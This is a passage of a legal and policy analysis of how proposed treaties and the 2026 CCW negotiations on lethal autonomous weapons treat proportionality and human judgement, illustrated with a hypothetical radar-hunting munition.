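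If the commander of the radar mission expects the enemy to jam the link for the whole two hours, the first three drafts would prohibit the launch, and Palestine's probably would too. They are stricter here than the ICRC, which would accept a munition that destroys or neutralises itself where supervision is not feasible. They make no exception for a jammed munition over empty desert, where the ability to intervene would hardly protect anyone.

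Palestine's definition creates another difficulty because it includes mines that explode under pressure. Nobody can supervise an ordinary anti-vehicle mine or switch it off remotely, so a treaty based on the Palestinian draft could outlaw many mines that the CCW now permits under restrictions. Palestine points out that a pressure sensor cannot tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, which is a reason to be wary of these mines. But its paper does not discuss whether states would accept a treaty that outlawed them.

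### The same parameters with stricter limits

Three of the four drafts rely on the kinds of mission parameters that the United States and its allies also recommend:

| Draft | Targets | Time, area and strikes | Civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Palestine | Never people; generally military objectives by nature | Short periods, limited space, limited number or scale of strikes | Use only where none are present |
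| Pakistan | Only military objectives by nature | Limits on time, area and scale | Use only where none are present |
| Austria | No attacks on people that violate human dignity | As tight as informed judgement requires | No fixed rule |
| Argentina and others | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |

Austria (2025) told UN consultations in New York that limits on target types, duration and area are "important measures to achieve meaningful human control". American officials could agree that such limits help a commander comply with the law, but they would object to a treaty that made the limits compulsory or that banned a launch the commander had reasonably judged proportionate.

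With a working link, the drafts would differ on whether to allow the radar mission. Pakistan and Palestine would not allow it because civilians may be present, which is also the ICRC's reason. Austria would allow it if the commander knew enough about the roads to make an informed judgement. The draft protocol would probably allow it too, if operators could supervise the munition and the harm was not excessive.

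Palestine's reliance on places without civilians does not fit well with another part of its paper, where it rejects letting armies use weapons against people in areas from which civilians are excluded. One of its reasons is that such a restriction would be unreliable and would shift the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians. A family that drives into the radar munition's square faces the same danger. The comparison is not exact, since a radar cannot surrender or be wounded, but the worry about unreliability applies in both cases.

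### Legal, technical and moral arguments

The sponsors give legal, technical and moral reasons for keeping the judgement with people, and often combine them in a single sentence. They argue that IHL presupposes human judgement, that machines cannot make the assessment well enough, and that machines should not make it however well they perform. Progress in AI affects each argument differently.

Kmentt summarized the legal argument by saying that the principles of IHL "were written for humans". This is plainly true as history, but it does not show that a commander must judge each strike separately, because the drafters of 1977 may not have considered software. The argument is stronger when it rests on responsibility, since even a munition that estimated harm perfectly could not be held responsible in court for a strike. But the United States and Russia also hold that the law binds people, and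 they conclude that a person can comply with it by setting limits before launch.

Austria's more useful legal argument is that existing law is neither sufficient nor clear enough, because states differ widely over what "control" and "predictability" mean. It also argues that a legal review of a new weapon is only as effective as the rules are specific. Under Pakistan's proposal, lawyers reviewing the radar munition would have to check whether its design confines it to places without civilians and whether an operator can always interrupt it, which engineers can help them determine.

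Advances in technology could weaken the technical argument more than the others. Palestine wrote that nobody could preprogram a weapon for every situation. This objection is strongest against software that follows a list of rules, because a system that learns from examples does not need a separate instruction for each combination of market, radar and air raid. Palestine would also avoid machine learning in these weapons, because users may be unable to understand or predict what such a system does. An engineer would have to overcome both objections, and better methods of explaining what a learned system does would weaken the second.

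In a 2025 submission on military AI, Pakistan described human judgement and context-sensitive decisions as "inherently difficult for AI systems to replicate". This wording is easier to defend than Pakistan's 2023 claim about machines of any sophistication, but it allows that AI systems might overcome the difficulty.

Two of the technical objections would apply even to very capable software. Developers would still have no agreed answers to test it against, and a munition without a communications link could not learn that the air raid had been cancelled. But both problems affect human commanders too, so they support short missions and working links more clearly than they support preferring a human to a machine.

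The moral argument depends least on how well the weapons perform. The Philippines presented the draft protocol as a way to prevent machines from "taking over decisions involving life-or-death". Brazil told the General Assembly in 2025 that accountability for such decisions "cannot be delegated to algorithms". Austria connects the argument to the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Palestine cites a 2021 Ipsos survey in which the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that they would cross a moral line. The survey is some evidence about public conscience, but it concerned autonomous weapons in general, not the weighing of incidental harm.

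The moral objection is strongest against weapons that target people, because such a weapon must represent a person as a pattern of data and attack whoever matches it. The radar munition does not do this, and a person has already decided what risk to bystanders is acceptable. The objection applies to this mission only if the weapon takes over that decision. It is a strong reason against letting machines weigh proportionality, but it does not determine how long before a strike the commander may make that judgment.

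The moral argument may also mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose that over a whole war, machines that did the weighing would cause 500 civilian deaths and human commanders would cause 600 for the same military gains. Anyone who insists on human judgement for moral reasons has to accept the extra 100 deaths, or show that people could use the machines' estimates and do just as well. The sponsors' texts do not discuss such a case. No such figures exist, but if they did, only the moral argument, of the three, would clearly still favour the commanders.

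### Weapons that might harm fewer civilians

Opponents of strict rules say a treaty could forbid the less harmful weapon, as Schmitt and Thurnher argued about a complete ban. India has told the GGE that emerging technologies could improve compliance with IHL. The radar mission shows how a fixed rule might increase civilian deaths. If the treaty prohibits the munition because civilians may be present, the army may fire rockets at the same four radars instead. Suppose the rockets' blast covers four times the area, and people are equally likely to be anywhere in it. Expected deaths then rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per radar, and from 0.8 to 3.2 in total. If that is still not excessive, existing law permits the rockets, and the treaty prevents the army from choosing the munition as a precaution.

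Austria's 2025 draft resolution at the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". The sponsors would keep such benefits partly through the two-tier approach, which the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called widely supported. It would still let an army put better sensors and smaller warheads into weapons that an operator supervises. Stop Killer Robots (2024) quotes Argentina, a sponsor of the draft protocol, as wanting a balance between "defensive needs and humanitarian protection".

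This is a good defence of Austria's rules and the draft protocol, because both would allow a supervised munition near civilians if the expected harm was not excessive. It does not work for the stricter rule in the Pakistani and Palestinian drafts, which would forbid launching the munition even if it had a working link, an attentive operator and the smallest warhead available.

Pakistan and Austria also object to counting only the deaths from each strike. Pakistan argues that governments may start wars more readily if they risk few of their own soldiers, and that fast autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis unintentionally. Austria adds that terrorist groups may acquire such weapons. If a weapon halves the harm per strike but leads to three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half. This is a fair reason to look beyond single attacks, although neither government offers evidence of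 how large the effect would be. Remotely piloted aircraft also spare the attacker's soldiers, so part of the objection applies to weapons that a treaty on autonomy would not cover.

A treaty could address the opponents' point by allowing an autonomous weapon to be used near civilians if every available alternative would harm more of them. None of the four drafts includes this exception. It would require the commander to compare the weapons before each launch, and would restore much of the discretion that Pakistan and Palestine want to remove.

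## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

The set of elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 is the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that both supporters and opponents of a treaty have accepted. It requires control and human judgement over these weapons, but it does not settle how long before a strike a commander may judge proportionality, or whether part of that judgement may be expressed as a number in the weapon's software. Earlier drafts came closer to settling these questions.

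### The texts of 2019 to 2025

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, none of which mentions proportionality. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to the weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use is lawful. It may take place at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on the weapon and the operational context. Almost every position in the debate fits this wording, because it covers both an officer who approves each strike and a programmer who writes a casualty limit into the weapon years before a war.

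The GGE's 2019 report was more specific. According to a United Nations transcript, the US delegation said on 1 September 2026 that the group had concluded in this report that humans must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command. By the US account, the group had also stressed the risk of civilian casualties and accepted that IHL could require someone to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible. States had therefore agreed by 2019 that people apply the proportionality rule, but had not agreed when they must do so.

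In its 2023 report, the GGE shifted its focus from interaction to control over these weapons, which it described as necessary to uphold IHL, including proportionality. It also recommended that states, when necessary, limit an operation's target types, duration, area and scale. The American-backed draft articles of that year contained much the same limits.

From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked with a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would have banned autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. This was a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". Delegations still disagreed about what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details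 of elements* (2025).

By the end of 2025, the phrase was part of a requirement instead of a ban. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, including proportionality. The draft lists five measures by which states "should" ensure it. A human would assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Those responsible for using the weapon would be able to anticipate and control its effects. The other three measures concern changes to the mission parameters, deactivation, and where and against what the weapon could operate.

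This draft supports advance human assessment better than it supports machine weighing. A human has to assess whether the attack is lawful, but the commander of the radar mission could do so at noon and then let the munition search for two hours. The draft sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require a person to approve each radar.

### The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit

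The December draft also prohibited using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit what they will do in an attack, "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". The July 2026 draft kept this ban as paragraph 32, and the ICRC called it essential.

The ban applies to a particular use, so the same munition could be lawful over a desert and unlawful over a town. Both conditions must be met. A commander who cannot confine a weapon's effects may not use it, even if they know exactly what it will do. Nor may a commander use a weapon confined to a small area without knowing who lives there.

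The original radar mission probably passes if the 5% risk estimate comes from good intelligence. As under the Dutch standard of 2015, a guess would not be enough.

The case of the unforeseen market is harder to judge. On a strict reading, the munition's effects could not be anticipated, because nobody expected 20 people to be there. But the words "as required by IHL" suggest the ordinary standard of what a reasonable commander could have expected, and under that standard an unforeseeable market does not make the launch unlawful. On 1 September, Singapore's delegate defended the word "anticipated", arguing that IHL is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate.

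A preset harm threshold could help a commander meet the second condition, because the munition will not fire when its estimate of the harm exceeds the threshold. It helps less with the first, because the commander also needs to know how often the sensors miss civilians in order to anticipate the effects. Suppose the threshold is one expected death per strike and the market is open. The munition holds fire if it detects the crowd. But if its sensors miss such a crowd one time in five, the expected deaths from that strike are 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the threshold.

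An attack can pass the test and still be disproportionate. A commander who knew that the market would open could anticipate the 10 deaths, but the proportionality rule might still forbid the strike. The ban only ensures that commanders have the information they need to judge proportionality.

### What changed between the drafts

The chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft report on 7 July. On 11 August he circulated further suggestions for compromise, which were the main subject of the final session. When that session opened on 31 August, he told delegates they had only 30 more hours in the room, according to a United Nations transcript. The July draft had put the main requirement on human judgement and its measures together in paragraph 36, while his August suggestions spread the provisions over paragraphs 35 to 38.

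| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's proposal, debated on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement; the control may be direct or indirect |
| Context | Part of the main requirement | A separate paragraph on factors to consider |
| Limits on the operation | Target types, duration, area, number of strikes | Target types, duration, area |
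| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | No such restriction |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it |

By July, the main requirement had already lost the term "context-appropriate". The separate paragraph kept the idea by listing the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as factors to consider, as the 2019 guiding principles had done. The change weakened the text only a little, because "context-appropriate" never set a minimum level of control, and armed forces could have used it to justify less control as well as more. Sri Lanka warned that militaries could likewise invoke the operational context in the new paragraph to lower the threshold of control.

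The loss of the restriction on targets matters more. The ICRC described the December draft as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, but the draft used only the less precise term "military objects". A civilian lorry carrying ammunition is a lawful target because of its use, and a government could have argued that this use made it a military object. The ICRC proposed the clearer wording in August because a target that is military only through its use may become civilian again before the strike. It repeated the request on 1 September. The chair's later account of the adopted text mentions no such restriction.

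### "Control and human judgement"

The chair's suggestions also reversed the order of "human judgement and control", and in the new order "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel, which had objected to the old phrase, supported the change. It argued that the old word order made it easy to read the text as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon. The United Kingdom, Japan and Australia also supported the change. The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses to comply with IHL, and that human judgement is the critical part.

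Opponents of the change came from across the usual groups. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both terms. Pakistan pointed out that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and feared that "control" alone would suggest that a machine could control itself. China also wanted to restore the earlier word order. Norway called the reversal a major concession but would accept it as part of a package. Sri Lanka wanted judgement to come first because assessing proportionality takes subjective reasoning that, in its view, machines cannot perform.

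Both versions require human judgement, so neither allows the munition to do the weighing by itself. They differ on what happens after that judgement. Suppose the commander decides before launch that no strike may go ahead beside a crowd, and the munition's software later detects the market and aborts. The software has then exercised control based on a human's judgement. The new wording accommodates this more easily, and there seems to be little reason for the law to prohibit it if the software works.

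States kept the new word order. On 4 September, hours before adoption, Türkiye used the phrase "control and human judgment" throughout its statement on how it understood the text, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Whether one judgement before launch is enough

A clause in the chair's paragraph 36 addressed the central issue in the dispute over timing. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined "on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the weapon's use would comply with IHL.

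The clause comes close to defining advance human assessment. The commander of the radar mission considers the roads, the radars and the warhead, concludes that the expected harm is not excessive, and launches. Norway objected that the clause suggested "a pre-activation determination is enough". It accepted that this can be true, but said that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination would become "a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". A commander could satisfy the clause by judging carefully and in good faith, but still launch a munition that nobody could restrain afterwards.

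Both preferred Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement while the weapon operates. Norway wanted to add that this includes cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment.

Singapore replied that the Irish wording implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's software can abort an attack when its operator no longer can.

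Norway said the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This resolves the air-defence example, since the law does not expect a fresh proportionality assessment in the last two seconds, but it does not resolve the case of a two-hour search under jamming. If the law requires the commander to reconsider when a market opens, but the munition cannot receive messages, Norway's wording would seem to forbid the launch unless the duty to reassess is itself limited to what is feasible.

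Israel raised the opposite objection to the clause. It warned that people could read it as requiring a human determination for each specific use, and denied that IHL requires this. It wanted the paragraph to concern the "legal outcome" and to allow control whenever the use would comply with IHL. Israel's earlier statements had put human judgement at every stage of a weapon's life. Here it came much closer to the view that a lawful result is enough, however people and machines arrive at it. That view, taken to its logical conclusion, would permit machines to weigh proportionality, although Israel did not argue for this and supported a general reference to human judgement in the same paragraph.

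The United Kingdom's delegate said that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, and that armed forces put these judgements into effect through "measures of control". Those measures can apply to the weapon or to where and how it is used. For the radar mission, they would include excluding a village from the square and keeping a link to the munition.

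### The measures and whether they are compulsory

States also disagreed about whether a commander has to take all of the listed measures. The ICRC considered them a minimum required for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It noted that the text set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel wanted to introduce the list with "can include, where appropriate". The chair's introduction, which Norway called "quite clever", made the measures neither mandatory nor optional and left unclear whether a commander may omit one.

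The United States took a less permissive position than Israel. It said the rules on attacks always require three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thorough these measures were, but not whether they were required.

The US delegate objected to the chair's wording, in which the human assessment concerned "legal obligations". The United States proposed instead an assessment of anticipated effects, "including the expected death or injury to civilians" and damage to civilian objects. This is closer to proportionality in one respect, because it names the harm that the commander has to estimate. But it omits the military advantage against which that harm is weighed, and it does not specify who makes the assessment, so the wording alone would allow software to do it. The United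 States would answer that the assessment takes place within a human chain of command that applies the rules.

The American delegate also thought that saying people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, since they are legally expected to do so as necessary. The United States was more cautious about later intervention, proposing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible", partly in response to Ireland's concern about long gaps between judgement and strike. A commander could still launch a jammed munition under that wording.

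#### The number of strikes

The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements, with the support of Türkiye, South Korea and Denmark. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway accepted that the "scale" of an operation already covered the number, but argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

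Norway's version would cap the total and also require the commander to reassess the attack partway through. If the radar munition needed new approval after two strikes, the commander could consider whether the remaining radars were still worth the risk, and might by then have learned of the market. A fixed limit of four keeps the worst case at 16 deaths but doesn't require the commander to reassess.

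China objected to more of the list. It wanted to drop scale, duration and geographical scope and keep only the types of target, because forces may need different methods in different battles. A commander could then satisfy this measure by specifying a type of radar as the target, although the size of the search area has far more influence on who is likely to be nearby.

#### Changes to the mission

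Under the chair's text, a weapon could not substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the modification. Belgium noticed that this could be any human, so an employee of the weapon's manufacturer might approve a change the weapon proposed. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human operating the system.

The gap is serious for proportionality because an engineer at a company may know whether a larger search area is technically safe for the munition, but is unlikely to know which farms are inhabited or what the air raid needs. Israel wanted instead to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL, because a system might lawfully update itself within limits set beforehand. The United States also found the clause problematic in practice and in law, and China thought it went too far. The text still contained a clause on the subject on 4 September,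 when Türkiye recorded its reading of paragraph 36(d).

### The last night

The chair circulated a revised draft report on 3 September, according to UNODA. On the evening of 4 September, with the text unfinished, he stopped the clock and moved the delegates to another room. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on the text on Saturday, 5 September, though officially it was still Friday.

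Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that the American and Russian delegations had rewritten much of the text in the final 15 hours, according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a story by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds from the Post's account that the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

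IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported three deletions: a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before a strike. It gave the last the most prominence.

Neither the December draft nor the proposals that delegations discussed on 1 September contained a duty to review every target. Such a duty would have ended the dispute over advance assessment, because the commander of the radar mission could no longer have left the choice of radars to the munition. The Post may be describing the clause on human assessment of legal obligations, which the United States had wanted to replace. If so, the deletion was a loss, because it removed an explicit statement that a human assesses the law, but it did not remove a rule that someone must check each target.

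Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that the December draft had no language on predictability and that observers raised this at a consultation in January. The July draft required the weapons' functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the language on predictability was removed in September. The removal matters for proportionality because a commander who cannot predict when a munition will mistake a lorry for a radar cannot estimate the harm. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would still cover the worst cases, but a separate requirement would have obliged engineers to deal with the problem long before a commander faced it.

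The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. By his account, the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also includes measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" resembles wording that the United States had proposed in place of the broader "international law, in particular IHL".

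Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but regarded the text as a solid basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the report without changing its position. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion as Austria.

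The adopted definition, at least, clearly covers the radar munition. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair said for the record that a weapon falls outside the definition if personnel have themselves determined a specific group of targets, but not if they have chosen only a category from which the system picks.

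The definition is less clear for networks of weapons and sensors. Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new phrase "operating together" is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. It may then also be unclear which commander should have assessed the harm.

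### Whether a preset harm threshold would be lawful

Neither the December draft nor the chair's account of the adopted elements includes a maximum number of civilian deaths, and the text leaves open whether such a limit is acceptable. That depends on who sets the limit and when, and on which of the competing readings a government adopts.

The easiest case is a commander who studies the square, judges the mission proportionate and adds a threshold of one expected civilian death per strike. The United States could readily accept this, because a human has judged the particular operation and the threshold further limits civilian harm. If any strike within the limit might still be excessive, the ICRC could accept the threshold but not the launch.

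Norway's reading causes difficulty only after launch. If the market opens and the sensors detect it, the munition holds fire, so the commander's earlier judgement takes effect without a communications link. But the threshold does not change if the radars' military value falls, so a state that accepts Norway's argument would want the commander to be able to lower the threshold or recall the munition.

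If the manufacturer fixed the threshold years earlier and the commander relied on it to launch without considering the area, the attack would not meet the chair's wording of 1 September, because nobody would have determined compliance from that attack's anticipated effects. Bangladesh had asked for more than "a general legal assessment". A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security went further, proposing that people assess what the law requires "in specific operational circumstances", with proportionality as the example. On Israel's reading, by contrast, the decisive fact would be whether the strikes complied with IHL. Over open country, they might comply if the factory limit were very conservative.

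The third version is Schmitt and Thurnher's later proposal, in which software adjusts the casualty threshold. For example, the munition might raise its threshold from one death to four when it detects that several radars are working together. That increase looks substantial, but governments could disagree over whether a casualty threshold is a "mission parameter". Türkiye could treat the adjustment as a function within authorised parameters if the commander approved the exact change before launch, but it would be much harder to say that any human had authorised a figure the software worked out from experience.

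States that want to use preset thresholds can therefore cite the text's references to indirect control and to limiting effects, while states that oppose them can cite its requirement of human judgement. Türkiye's statement that the text creates no new legal standards makes agreement on its meaning even less likely, since each government can fall back on its own view of existing law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

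The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on future work. Support for going further had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By 4 September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties among them, just over half.

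On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and bases part of the account on what delegates said in the corridors. Supporters of a treaty first gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly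 objected to both expressions, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The GGE will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, Jurist reported, while Russia again relied on existing law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Before the conference, China had asked only for a mandate acceptable to all, and the United Kingdom had asked for one with broad support. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

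The mandate leaves the question of proportionality more open than a negotiating mandate would have. Under one proposal made during the week, the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That approach would let states write down that a human must judge proportionality, which nearly all of them accept. However, a maximum age for the commander's information or a ban on launching near civilians would probably count as new rules.

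The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, up from 156 the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

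The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, does not need consensus. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did so in 1997 and got strict rules within a year or so, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.
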